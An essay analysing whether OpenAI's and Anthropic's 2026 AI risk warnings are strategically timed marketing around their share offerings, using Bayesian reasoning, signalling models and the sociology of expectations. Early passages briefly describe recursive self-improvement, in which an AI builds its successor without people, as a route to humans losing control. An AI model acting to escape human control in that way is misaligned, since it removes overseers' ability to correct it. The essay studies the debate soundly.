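# Testing the Claim That AI Companies' Risk Warnings Are Strategically Timed Marketing

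## The accusation, who makes it, and who rejects it

In June 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic, the American companies behind the chatbots ChatGPT and Claude, both warned that AI might soon do much of the work of building better AI. In the same fortnight both announced that they had taken the first formal step towards an initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares to the general public. *OpenAI, Anthropic warn of AI dangers*, a report by the news agency AFP published in The Star, quotes Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University and a prominent critic of the industry, as saying the companies' talk of a slowdown "comes off to me as pre-IPO marketing".

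Critics have argued for years that AI companies issue risk warnings when the warnings help them raise money, launch products or shape regulation. A risk warning here is a public statement that AI, or one of the company's own models, could cause serious harm. The critics disagree about what the companies gain. Some of the people who reject the charge have a financial stake in the companies, and others do not.

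Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had sent draft papers for a share offering to the US securities regulator, the SEC. Three days later it published *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro, who heads its research institute, and Jack Clark, one of its founders. They disclosed that Claude now writes more than 80 per cent of the code added to the company's codebase. They wrote that this trend, taken far enough, ends in recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor without people. They said this had not happened and might never happen, but that it could raise the risk of humans losing control of AI. They thought the world would benefit from having the option to slow or pause development of the most advanced AI.

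On 8 June, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, published *Built for broad benefit* (2026). Most of it describes AI's promise, with a long comparison to the arrival of electricity. Altman and Pachocki also proposed an international organisation that could coordinate a slowdown, and wrote that by March 2028 AI systems working with human researchers "may" do a significant fraction of OpenAI's research. AFP reported this as a prediction that self-improving AI would arrive by that date, which is a much stronger claim. OpenAI announced its own draft filing the same day. In a statement printed by Fortune (2026), the company said it did so because it expected the news to leak.

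### The companies, their money and their publications

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit laboratory. It is now a business partly owned by a non-profit foundation, and OpenAI points out that the foundation's stake gains value as the business succeeds. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 as a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors may weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. Both companies sell subscriptions and access to their AI models, and both have relied on outside investors to pay for the enormous amount of computing the models need.

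Much of that money arrives in funding rounds, in which a company sells new shares privately at a price that implies a value for the whole firm. Anthropic raised $65 billion in late May 2026 at a valuation of $965 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI's most recent round, in March, valued it at $852 billion, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Joins a Massive AI IPO Pipeline Now Worth $3.6 Trillion* (2026).

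A public offering is a larger step with more legal requirements. The company must first file a Form S-1, or prospectus, with the SEC, describing its business, finances and risks. It may submit a confidential draft so that the SEC can start its review early, as TechRepublic's *OpenAI Starts IPO Process With Confidential SEC Filing* (2026) explains. Both companies did this in June. Anthropic went public in November and raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

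When AI companies launch a new model, they usually publish a safety report describing how they tested it for dangerous abilities, such as skill at breaking into computers, and what precautions they took. These reports can be alarming, and they appear on launch day because the launch is the reason they exist. This pattern, called release-driven disclosure, places a great many risk warnings right beside commercial events (dated events that affect a company's income or value) without anyone having chosen the date for effect. In June 2026, AFP reported that each company was releasing a new model roughly every four to six weeks.

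Warnings outside the safety reports range from job losses to human extinction. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that AI could eliminate as many as half of entry-level white-collar jobs, worsen inequality, and develop destructive tendencies in ways nobody foresees, according to a Wall Street Journal article that To Vima carried. Other warnings concern cyberattacks or weapons.

### From GPT-2 to the share offerings

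In February 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, a text generator, for fear of misuse, and some researchers accused it of seeking publicity. Several people who worked at OpenAI then went on to found Anthropic, and they are still associated with the episode. In *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* (2026), a blogger looked back on GPT-2 as "quaint" and called a pause "pretty convenient" for a company that would keep earning billions in revenue while its competitors stood still. He acknowledged that the company might be right this time.

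Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, introduced the term "criti-hype" in the 2021 essay *You're Doing It Wrong: Notes on Criticism and Technology Hype*. Hype is promotional talk about a technology's future that raises attention and expectations, whether or not the predictions come true. Criti-hype is criticism that accepts the promotional claims and presents them as dangers. The blog post *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug* recounts a favourite example of the novelist and technology critic Cory Doctorow, the belief that Meta, the owner of Facebook, has something close to a mind-control ray for selling things. Anyone who repeats that belief in horror is also repeating Meta's pitch to investors.

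Vinsel aimed the term at critics, but others have since applied it to sellers. A Vice programme on AI doom, for example, described such talk as what people tell you "when they're selling something". The change matters because an outside critic can spread a company's inflated claims without anyone there planning it.

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful models, and more than 30,000 people signed it. In May the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement from another non-profit, the Center for AI Safety, calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) listed the ways in which talk of extinction benefits technology companies. It makes their products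 sound powerful, draws investment, helps with recruitment, lets executives dominate debates about regulation, and takes attention away from copyright and surveillance. The three writers did not infer that these benefits were the motive for such talk.

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model so good at finding software flaws that the company would not release it to the public. Sceptics saw the refusal as advertising. When the June papers followed, many of these sceptics felt they were seeing the same tactic again.

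### What the critics think the warnings are for

Marcus thinks they are for investors and the public. He told reporters that Anthropic wants people "to talk about an option they don't actually plan to take", and he called the pause proposal "cost-free" rhetoric ahead of the share offering, according to Outlook Business. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, also doubts the offer to slow down, and he said in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* that he did not see "the cause for concern". Activists in the Stop AI movement also call the companies' pledges empty words, but they believe the danger is real.

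Marcus's version of the accusation is ambiguous. Frightening claims might attract investors by making the product sound powerful, but Marcus told AFP that the slowdown talk was an effort "to address public backlash", which would make it a form of reassurance. Both are marketing, but they would appear in different statements. The Stack reported that Marcus has vowed to bet against OpenAI's shares if the company goes public, so he may have an interest of his own.

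David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's chief adviser on AI, made the best-known version of the regulatory accusation on 14 October 2025, when he wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Regulatory capture happens when an industry, or one firm in it, bends regulation to its own advantage. Sacks was answering an essay in which Clark had called himself "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading (Lee, 2025, *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target*). He argues that fear leads to rules, and that large companies can bear the cost of complying more easily than start-ups. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has made similar arguments. He also thinks the fears are mistaken, because he believes systems built on today's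 language models will never rival human intelligence.

Sacks can point to Anthropic's support for state-level regulation and its opposition to a federal bill to block such regulation for ten years, both reported in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025). But the same article reports that Anthropic was the only major AI laboratory to back SB 53, a Californian law that demands more transparency from leading laboratories. This complicates his accusation, because Anthropic is a leading laboratory and most start-ups are not.

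Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging app Signal, argues that the warnings focus on the wrong danger, because the real one is already here in lost jobs, wider surveillance and concentrated power. Nicolas Kayser-Bril of AlgorithmWatch, a European organisation that monitors automated decision-making, develops this objection into a theory of corporate strategy in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* (2026). He argues that AI executives delay regulation by pointing to future catastrophes, as tobacco executives did in the 1950s by asking for more research. As evidence, he says that European and American policy documents from before 2023 listed proven risks such as discrimination, but that in September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the President of the European Commission, repeated the extinction sentence, and some months later she pushed to weaken much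 of the EU's AI Act.

The order of events suggests a link, but it cannot show that the first caused the second, especially since companies that dislike a law can simply lobby against it. Kayser-Bril thinks a secret agreement among executives is unlikely. He supposes that they noticed which story worked and kept telling it.

Competitors also make the accusation. Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos* reports that Altman called Anthropic's handling of Mythos "fear-based marketing" and compared it to building a bomb and then selling the shelter for $100 million. At the launch, however, Anthropic gave $100 million in usage credits to the companies and organisations that joined the programme and donated $4 million to open-source security work, according to Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*. Free credits are also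 a common way to win customers. Altman's remark shows at least that the accusation can itself serve a commercial purpose.

These versions of the accusation conflict. Sacks thinks warnings lead to too much regulation, while Kayser-Bril thinks they lead to too little. Someone who loosely held both views could treat any law, or the absence of one, as proof.

### The replies

Concern about dangerous AI is older than the companies. Bristow and colleagues trace its roots to problems of control that theorists described in the mid-twentieth century. Altman wrote in February 2015, most of a year before OpenAI existed, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. He had no AI product to sell, which is evidence that he believed the warning. It doesn't explain why a sincere person warns at some times and not at others, and by 2024 Altman was saying much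 less about extinction than he once had.

The second reply is that some technology executives play down the danger, though they too would have reason to warn of it if such warnings helped sell AI. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said in 2016 that fear of an AI takeover was closer to hysteria than to a valid worry. Jeff Bezos of Amazon has called the idea overhyped, and Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes most of the chips that AI runs on, has likened the technology to a microwave oven.

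That is a strong point against the idea that fear helps AI sales in general, but a weaker one against the idea that it helps Anthropic. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes the company's identity as "wrapped around warning the world about AI risk". Meta has the opposite interest, because strict rules could end its practice of giving models away for anyone to download.

People with no shares to sell also give the warnings. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most-cited researchers in the field, signed the statement on extinction risk. An analyst at the Council on Foreign Relations treated Anthropic's June proposal as a serious, if extremely complex, exercise in arms control. There are independent people on the other side too. Mark Riedl, a computing professor at Georgia Tech, wrote that the big companies were all boarding a self-improvement "hype train". The independent warnings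 refute the claim that companies invented the danger, but they do not establish the companies' own reasons for speaking.

Anthropic's Clark called Sacks's attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. A week later, Amodei published a long rebuttal of what he called inaccurate claims about Anthropic's policies. The investor Reid Hoffman defended the company as "one of the good guys" and disclosed that his firm had invested in it.

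Some observers allow for both sincere and self-interested motives. Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, saw "some marketing, and a lot of very sincere beliefs" in the June paper. The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks* offers a charitable reading, that the companies want guardrails to bind everyone equally, and an uncharitable one, that the papers are an easy way to protect their reputations. Neither company answered The Next Web's questions.

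Both sides argue mostly from selected episodes. Critics cite Mythos and the June filings. Defenders cite *Machines of Loving Grace*, a glowing essay about AI's benefits that Amodei published in October 2024, when Anthropic was looking for investors and, if the accusation were right, a frightening essay should have attracted more money. Clark's forecast in early May 2026 can be used by either side. He told Axios that there was a better than 60 per cent chance of an AI model fully training its successor by the end of 2028. He said this more than three weeks before the share filing, which seems to count in his favour, but Anthropic raised its $65 billion later the same month. New models arrive every few weeks, so it is usually possible to find a commercial event near any given warning.

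## Turning the accusation into claims that evidence could refute

An accusation of strategic timing that would fit any date cannot be refuted, so it is useless as a finding. Much of the difficulty comes from treating four questions as one: whether the speaker believes the warning, whether it is true, whether someone chose its date for the company's advantage, and whether the company benefited. Each can be answered yes or no, and all sixteen combinations of answers are logically possible.

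### Belief, truth, timing and benefit

A warning is sincere if the speaker believes it, and strategically timed if the speaker chose its date for commercial or political benefit. Sincere people often time their statements this way. For example, someone who waits for a good week to ask for a pay rise usually believes they deserve one.

Altman's forecasts about jobs look like a sincere but mistaken warning. In June 2025 he said that a lot of jobs would go away. In May 2026 he said he had been "pretty wrong", because he had expected AI to eliminate more entry-level office jobs by then. *Sam Altman and Dario Amodei are both walking back their AI jobs* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports his defence that he saw a real risk at the time and thought people should talk about it. He added that it might still happen. His own word is the only evidence here of what he believed in 2025, but the failed forecast doesn't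 show that he was insincere.

The opposite case is an executive who privately thinks the danger is nonsense, warns about it to impress customers, and turns out to be right. This case has to stay hypothetical, because establishing insincerity takes a confession or a leak. *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes the general point that executives' schemes have no bearing on how smart machines would behave. Conversely, a company may still have exploited the danger even if it is real.

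A sincere warning can also come out on a convenient day. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* points out that Anthropic's $65 billion funding round, its draft share filing and its paper on slowing down all came within a week. The writer, a disappointed engineer who had recommended the company by name, nonetheless does not think Clark is cynical. Clark made the public case for withholding GPT-2 in 2019, when he was OpenAI's policy director, and has kept returning to the same worry. The convenient date does not show that he had stopped believing it, although such an old belief does not explain why the paper appeared on 4 June rather than in April or August.

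Some warnings seem to have brought the company mostly trouble. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had worked at Anthropic for four months, resigned and accused the leading laboratories of "gambling with our lives". The head of Anthropic's alignment science, the research on making models behave as their developers intend, replied publicly, agreeing that AI could kill humanity and putting the chance of it within a decade above 10 per cent. The resignation determined the timing of that reply. Axios described the laboratories as "in full panic" about public opinion, while members of Congress from both parties called for regulation. A warning that loses a company goodwill in Congress may still impress its investors, so a test of whether the company benefited has to specify the benefit and the period.

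### Six explanations and what each would look like

When people say "marketing" they usually mean investor appeal, because a warning makes the product sound powerful, and investors and customers pay for power. The technology writer Karl Bode, in *Selling You The End Of The World*, called the June coverage "a lot of free marketing" for a company that wants people to overrate its software. Quanta Magazine (2026) carried a similar argument about safety reports. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 describes an alarming episode from testing but omits the prompts and human interventions that contributed to it. The article notes that companies publish these reports voluntarily and suggests that one might make its product sound scarier than it is because fear is good advertising.

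In Sacks's version of the accusation, companies gain a regulatory advantage because their warnings lead to rules that hurt smaller rivals. Whittaker and Kayser-Bril see the warnings as a distraction. Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026) reports that Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, also told the BBC that the companies are "saying 'look over here'" to draw attention away from environmental damage and the exploitation of workers.

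Two other explanations, release-driven disclosure and a response to new evidence, need no hidden motive. In the second, a company warns because it has just learned something worrying. Axios notes that the laboratories work with unreleased models weeks before the public sees them and have early training data on later models months ahead, so they may be warning about progress that outsiders cannot yet see. Outsiders will therefore find it hard to check this explanation when the warning is issued, but easier once the model is released and they can test whether it has the ability the company warned about.

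Finally, several of these may be true at once. In testimony reproduced on openparliament.ca, AI researcher David Krueger told Canadian parliamentarians that the "corporate PR stunt" story was "demonstrably false" because the concerns go back decades. He also conceded that executives may sometimes exaggerate to hype a product.

The table sets out what an investigator should expect to find if each explanation were the main reason for a company's warnings.

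| Explanation | Date | Audience | Content | Differences between companies | Private statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investor appeal | More warnings than usual in the weeks before funding rounds and share sales | Investors, customers, business press | The power of the company's own models | Companies raising money warn more than similar companies that are not | Staff discuss how a warning will go down with investors |
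| Regulatory advantage | Before hearings, votes and consultations, whatever the state of the company's finances | Legislators and officials | Particular rules, cheaper for the speaker than for its rivals | Large companies with closed models warn; start-ups and companies that give models away do not | Lobbyists ask for the same rules and discuss what they would cost rivals |
| Distraction | After bad publicity about present harms, or as lawmakers take those harms up | General press and legislators | Distant catastrophe, with little on bias, copyright or surveillance | Companies under most pressure over present harms warn most | Staff discuss changing the subject; lobbyists oppose rules on present harms |
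| Release-driven disclosure | Launch days and few others | Customers, researchers, regulators | Test results for the model on sale | Each company's warnings follow its own release calendar | Internal test reports match the published ones |
| Response to new evidence | Soon after an internal finding or an incident, wherever it falls in the commercial calendar | Whoever can act on it, including governments in confidence | Specific claims that grow or shrink with the evidence | Companies with similar evidence warn at similar times | Private concern comes first and is at least as strong |
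| Mixture | Evidence decides whether to warn, and commerce decides the week | Several at once | Real findings with some exaggeration | Companies with the same evidence choose different weeks, each convenient for itself | Genuine worry beside discussion of dates |

Dates separate these explanations less well than the other columns do. A new model gives a company a product to sell and new risks to worry about in the same few weeks, so investor appeal, release-driven disclosure and new evidence would all put warnings near launches. Excluding launch-day safety reports and checking what the remaining warnings are about both help. For example, a model launch would not explain a general essay on the fate of humanity published the week before a funding round closes.

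The explanation most likely to be true is that the warnings are partly marketing and partly sincere. It is also the easiest to abuse, because it fits any record unless its supporters specify how the two motives combine. For example, a company might decide whether to warn based on evidence but choose the week for commercial reasons. The delay between an internal finding and the public warning should then vary so that the warning comes at a commercially convenient time, whereas a company acting on evidence alone would show a fairly steady delay.

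### Choosing the direction before looking

On 26 May 2026 Rogelberg reported that Altman and Amodei were retreating from their predictions of mass job losses as they prepared "blockbuster IPOs". The Decoder's *Sam Altman and Dario Amodei walk back their AI job apocalypse predictions* described the retreat as "just in time" for the share sales. Axios' *AI evangelists chill out on worker-bloodbath rhetoric* also linked the softer tone to the expected offerings and to growing public dislike of AI, and advised readers to consider when executives make their predictions. On 11 June AFP's report in The Star described both men's companies as "sharpening" their warnings, again at a convenient moment for raising capital.

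In a little over two weeks, reporters linked both quieter and louder warnings to the same share sales. Either link is plausible by itself, but a theory that accepts both cannot be refuted, because somebody can find a commercial reason for executives' warnings to get louder, get quieter or stay about the same before an offering.

A person can honestly hold both views. Investors may like to hear that AI is powerful enough to be dangerous and dislike hearing that it will put voters and customers out of work. If companies time their warnings to suit investors, they should talk more about losing control of AI and less about job losses in the sixty days before an offering. This theory came from the events of May and June 2026, so those events can't also confirm it. It has to be tested on dates that nobody used to devise it, such as earlier funding rounds or the next company's offering.

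Flexibility has a price that statisticians can calculate. Suppose an investigator accepts a result if chance alone would produce one as strong only 5 per cent of the time. If she looks only for an increase in warnings, she will raise a false alarm in 5 per cent of cases where nothing is going on. If she will take an increase or a decrease, each at that standard, the figure is 10 per cent. Let her also choose afterwards between a window of a week, a month or a quarter, and between launches, funding rounds and votes in Congress, and she has eighteen chances to find something. If those were independent, at least one would succeed by luck about 60 per cent of the time. (They overlap, so the true figure is lower, but still far above 5.)

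Before collecting any dates, researchers should write down which kind of statement the theory predicts will become more or less common, before which events and within how many days, and what result would count against it. Defenders of the companies need to be equally specific. Amodei's optimistic 2024 essay counts against the accusation only if the accusation predicts fearful statements at fundraising time. If the companies are trying to calm the public, as in Marcus's other reading, an optimistic essay is to be expected.

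### How much one well-timed warning is worth

Suppose a critic has fixed the direction, and a warning appears a few days before a funding round. How much this should change anyone's mind depends on how often the same thing would happen if the accusation were false. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the accusation is true, divided by its probability if the accusation is false. Multiplying the prior odds of the accusation by this ratio gives the updated odds, so a ratio of 1 changes nothing.

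When commercial events are frequent, a warning's falling near one may be only weak evidence of marketing, even if the timing seems striking. If 80 per cent of marketing-driven warnings and 64 per cent of randomly dated warnings fall near a commercial event, that timing is 0.80 / 0.64 = 1.25 times as likely when marketing drove the warning. Someone who began with a 50 per cent belief that it did should move to odds of 1.25 to 1, or about 56 per cent.

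A warning that falls near no commercial event has a likelihood ratio of 0.20 / 0.36, or about 0.56, which lowers the probability that marketing drives the warnings from 50 to about 36 per cent. One such miss cancels between two and three hits. If a company issues ten warnings and eight fall near an event, the probability rises from 50 to about 65 per cent, but if only six do, it falls to about 27. A critic who lists only the hits would count ten out of ten and arrive at 90 per cent. These figures assume that the warnings are independent, which several from one busy fortnight are not.

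Random dating is also only one alternative to the marketing explanation. Another is release-driven disclosure, which would put practically all safety reports near a commercial event. Against that alternative, a launch-day report has a likelihood ratio of 0.80 / 1.00 = 0.8, which lowers a 50 per cent probability of marketing to 44 per cent. The date of such a report therefore slightly favours release-driven disclosure and doesn't prove marketing.

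Rarer evidence can be much stronger. Suppose internal messages about which date would most impress investors came to light for 2 per cent of marketing-driven warnings and 0.1 per cent of others. With these invented numbers, such a message would be 20 times as likely to surface if the warning was marketing-driven, so finding one would raise the probability of that from 50 to 95 per cent. The message would be strong evidence about the timing, but it would not show whether the people choosing the date believed the warning.

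### Cheap talk and costly signals

Publishing a warning costs almost nothing. Economists call such messages cheap talk, and the standard model comes from Sobel and Crawford (1982), *Strategic Information Transmission*. A sender who knows something a receiver does not sends a message, and the receiver then takes an action that affects them both. In equilibrium, where neither side would gain by behaving differently, the sender never reveals everything. She divides the range of possible truths into blocks and reports only which block the truth is in. The closer the two sides' interests are, the more informative her message can be.

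Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4* of a game theory course at MIT, works through a small example that applies well to warnings. The danger is 0, 1/4, 1/2 or 3/4. The public wants its level of concern to match the danger, and the company wants concern to be 3/16 higher. When the danger is 0, an honest report leaves concern 3/16 below what the company wants, while a report of 1/4 leaves it only 1/16 above. So the company exaggerates, the public learns to expect it, and exact reports stop being informative. A vaguer code of "lowish" and "highish" can still work if 1/4 is much more likely than 0 and 3/4 is much more likely than 1/2.

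If the company wants as much alarm as possible regardless of the true risk, then in the simplest version of the model its warnings carry no information. Economists call this babbling. The warnings could still be true, but a listener who knows the motive should keep her earlier opinion and look elsewhere for evidence.

Comparisons are more credible than absolute claims. In another of Wolitzky's examples, a seller has two goods and the buyer will take at most one. The seller only wants a sale, but can credibly say which good is better because either answer benefits the seller equally. Making the comparison raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3. By the same logic, a company that gains from alarm in general can still be informative about whether cyberattacks worry it more than biological weapons, unless it gains more from alarm about one than the other.

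Few real statements are pure cheap talk. The economist Navin Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* places cheap talk at one end of a continuum and verifiable disclosure, where a speaker can keep quiet but cannot lie, at the other. An essay about the next decade is close to cheap talk, while a prospectus is further from it because false statements there carry legal liability.

Acts can carry information that words do not. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) gives an example in which an employer learns about applicants from their education. Workers in one group are worth 1 to the employer, and workers in the other are worth 2. A quantity *y* of education costs the first group *y* and the second group *y*/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone whose education reaches a threshold *y\** and 1 to everyone else. Reaching the threshold raises pay by 1, so the less productive workers won't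 reach it if *y\** is more than 1, and the more productive ones will if *y\** is less than 2. Any threshold between 1 and 2 therefore sorts the workers perfectly, even though education doesn't make them more productive in this example.

The sorting depends on education being harder for one group than for the other. If it were equally hard for both, both would get it or neither would, and the employer would learn nothing from it. People who point to the money a company has given up for safety often overlook this condition. The sacrifice is evidence of sincerity only if an insincere company would lose more by making it. Withholding a finished model can pass this test. Both kinds of company lose the same sales, but the sincere one also avoids a disaster it believes in, so it loses less overall. The test fails if the company expects the refusal itself to attract customers, since either kind of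 company would then give up little by withholding. Sceptics saw the handling of Mythos this way.

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) applied the idea to AI in a 2023 brief that described four ways a signal can be costly. A speaker can tie its hands with a public commitment, incur unrecoverable costs at the start, commit to costs in later instalments, or incur costs up front that it can recover over time. Public commitments are the most relevant to warnings and the easiest to abandon. Tech Trenches recounts that Anthropic promised in 2023 to pause development if its models became too capable for it to keep them safe, and dropped the promise in February 2026. By CSET's definition, the promise was a costly signal only if Anthropic stood to lose something by breaking it.

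### The claim that risk talk feeds hype

The investor-appeal version of the accusation rests on the causal claim that talk of catastrophe makes AI seem powerful and so brings in money. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) state that claim most carefully in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, as one step in what they call the Distraction Argument. Most of them are philosophers. Uuk also works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 letter calling for a pause, and so has a side in the dispute.

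In their reconstruction, the first premise is that talk of existential risk, by which they mainly mean human extinction, has four effects. It increases hype and investment. Technology executives come to dominate policy debates while arguing for self-regulation. Companies steer public discussion towards the future, and politicians write laws about AI that does not exist yet. The second premise is that if the talk has these effects, it distracts from harms that AI does today. The conclusion follows from the two premises, so the argument succeeds if both are true. For each effect, they examine whether it exists, whether risk talk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone.

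Funding for generative AI, which produces text and images, grew to $25.2 billion, nearly eight times its 2022 level. Swoboda and colleagues found no evidence that talk about AI risk caused this growth. They offered a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT prompted both the investment and the worry. They add that more money could pay for work on present harms as well as future ones.

Their story explains the boom as a whole well. It explains less about a single company's funding round, where a warning might still help the company raise slightly more. Having no evidence of such an effect is also weaker grounds for doubting it than testing for one and finding none. A proper test would compare the amounts raised by companies that warned more with those raised by similar companies that warned less in the same months. Researchers could also run an experiment in which some investors see a warning and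 others see a plain description of the same model, and compare what they would pay.

They accept that technology bosses are prominent but point out that academics, politicians and philanthropists also signed the 2023 extinction statement. Executives have long dominated policy debates in other industries, usually by playing dangers down, as tobacco and energy companies did. Kayser-Bril draws the opposite lesson from the same history. He writes that even the nuclear industry never tried advertising its potential catastrophes, so AI's leaders must be following a radically new strategy. The history can't settle this disagreement, because either cunning or worry could lead AI executives to behave differently from their predecessors.

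The evidence on the remaining effects is thinner. To show that companies also talk about present harms, the paper cites Google's chief executive, who in February 2024 called the biased pictures from its Gemini image generator "unacceptable". One apology cannot establish what companies usually talk about, which would take a count of many statements. To show that politicians were still addressing present harms, the paper notes that California's governor signed laws on deepfakes and vetoed a bill on catastrophic risk. That example is dated, because California has since adopted SB 53, which is aimed at the leading laboratories.

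People still make the investment claim, sometimes in reverse, with investment encouraging talk of AI risk. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) cites Whittaker and the scholar Shoshana Zuboff for the view that talk of a superintelligent takeover diverts attention from concentrated economic power, and adds that the investment bubble amplifies the distraction. If warnings and investment can each increase the other, a correlation between them would not show which came first.

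Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the argument's conclusion that talk of AI catastrophe distracts people from present harms. They registered their hypotheses beforehand and ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI as a catastrophe, its present harms, or its benefits, while a control group read none. In the first study, the catastrophe headlines raised people's rating of AI's capacity to cause catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale. Across the three studies, those headlines did not consistently lower concern about present harms, which stayed higher than concern about extinction.

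The second study shows why it helped to predict the direction of the effect in advance. The catastrophe headlines seemed to lower the expected impact of present harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, which narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance after correction for the number of tests. They also seemed to raise the expected likelihood of those harms by 0.36 points, but the evidence for this was even weaker. Without a prior prediction, a researcher could have reported that the headlines distracted people from present harms or that they did the opposite. In the third study, with 4,800 people, both effects shrank and could not be distinguished from chance. The participants were members of the public reacting to a few headlines, so the experiments leave open how legislators divide their time and whether frightened investors pay more.

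## What studies of biotechnology and nanotechnology found about promises and warnings

Since the early 1990s, a small group of sociologists has studied the promises people make about new technologies, mostly in biotechnology, nanotechnology and energy. They call their subject the sociology of expectations, and they study how claims about the future affect the present, including how they bring in money. They seldom ask whether the people making the claims believe them. Their work therefore helps explain how a warning might benefit a company, but it is little help in determining whether anyone timed it.

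### How a promise becomes an obligation

In the review *The sociology of expectations in science and technology*, Borup, Brown and colleagues (2006) describe expectations as current ideas about what a technology will be able to do. These ideas matter because firms invest, researchers choose projects and governments write policies based on abilities that nobody has yet demonstrated.

Harro van Lente, a Dutch innovation scholar and one of the review's four authors, had described the basic mechanism, known as the promise-requirement cycle, in his 1993 doctoral thesis and returned to it in *Forceful Futures* (2000). One of his cases was membrane technology, which separates substances by passing them through thin barriers. A simplified version of the cycle in that case would run as follows.

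Someone makes a broad promise, for example that membranes will replace costlier ways of purifying chemicals. Others take an interest and ask what the membranes would have to do, so the promise turns into requirements for a certain purity at a certain price by a certain year. These requirements justify a "protected space", meaning a budget and a team that can work for a while without showing a profit. When results come in, the backers compare them with the requirements and strengthen, weaken or drop the promise. The revised promise starts the next round. Borup and Konrad (2004), in *Expectations in Nanotechnology and in Energy*, point out that the gap between promise and performance may shrink with each round, but does not always.

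The cycle constrains the people who start it. A company that has persuaded a ministry to plan around its promise has to deliver something, and its rivals have to respond in case the promise is true. This can happen without anyone lying, and some may act on a promise they doubt because everyone else is acting on it.

A warning could go through the same cycle. If a company says that its models may soon help people make biological weapons, officials may demand tests for this, and that demand justifies a budget for a testing team. The results then strengthen or weaken the warning. The company that spoke first may end up with considerable influence over what the tests measure, whether or not it wanted that. It could therefore gain a regulatory advantage without frightening anyone into passing a particular law.

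*Navigating foresight in a sea of expectations* (van Lente, 2012) describes three effects of expectations. They give a project legitimacy, which lets it obtain money and patience before it has results. They give direction to researchers who face many possible paths. They also help funders, suppliers and regulators who have never met to prepare for the same future. Joly and Le Renard (2021), who studied genetics and nuclear energy, add that a promise can make a new technology look necessary. A warning can have that effect too, because saying that dangerous AI is coming whatever happens, and that careful people had better build it first, is an argument for building it.

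### Why these researchers do not ask who is honest

In 1990 nobody could check a promise about 2010. By 2010 everyone judged it by the outcome, so promoters who succeeded looked like visionaries and those who failed looked like frauds, even if both groups had known equally little. Many sociologists of science therefore follow a rule of symmetry, set out by David Bloor in the 1970s, and try to explain successful and failed claims in the same way.

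"You cannot hype alone," the political scientist Jascha Bareis says in *How to Study the Phenomenon of Tech Hype*, an interview with Hendrix (2026). An executive's bold claim does not become hype unless journalists repeat it, investors fund it and politicians plan around it. Each has their own reasons, and together they can produce much more hype than anyone intended.

Marché Arends, an investigative journalist who took part in the same interview, goes further. She investigated companies that recruit African workers to train AI models, and she wants to know who is accountable for harm. She therefore treats hype as a tool that powerful people use, and looks for where it starts and what they intended. The accusation against the AI companies is similar, since it attributes a motive to specific speakers. Research on collective processes can show that this motive is plausible, but it cannot prove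 that any particular company had it.

### Pig hearts, Icelandic genes and the missing revolution

Brown and Michael (2003), in *A Sociology of Expectations*, proposed studying people's expectations of a technology rather than trying to predict whether it would succeed. They asked people what they had once expected of xenotransplantation, the transplanting of animal organs and tissue into people, and how they now used that memory. They interviewed researchers, surgeons, regulators and patients' representatives, and ran focus groups with the public.

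In the early 1990s, new ways of transferring genes seemed to offer a way to stop the human body from rejecting pig organs, and a leading British company expected to begin clinical trials in 1996. A decade later, the people who had shared this optimism struggled to explain it. One prominent researcher recalled that heart surgeons had talked as if everyone would routinely receive a pig's heart at fifty, and that a large drug company had invested heavily because every patient with a pig organ would need drugs to suppress the immune system. But scientists who overcame the fastest form of rejection then found other immune barriers.

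The promise also shaped institutions. A government regulator explained that the committee overseeing the field had a transplant surgeon but no neurologist, because its founders had been thinking about whole organs. Nobody on the committee knew much about transplanting animal cells into the brain, another possible use.

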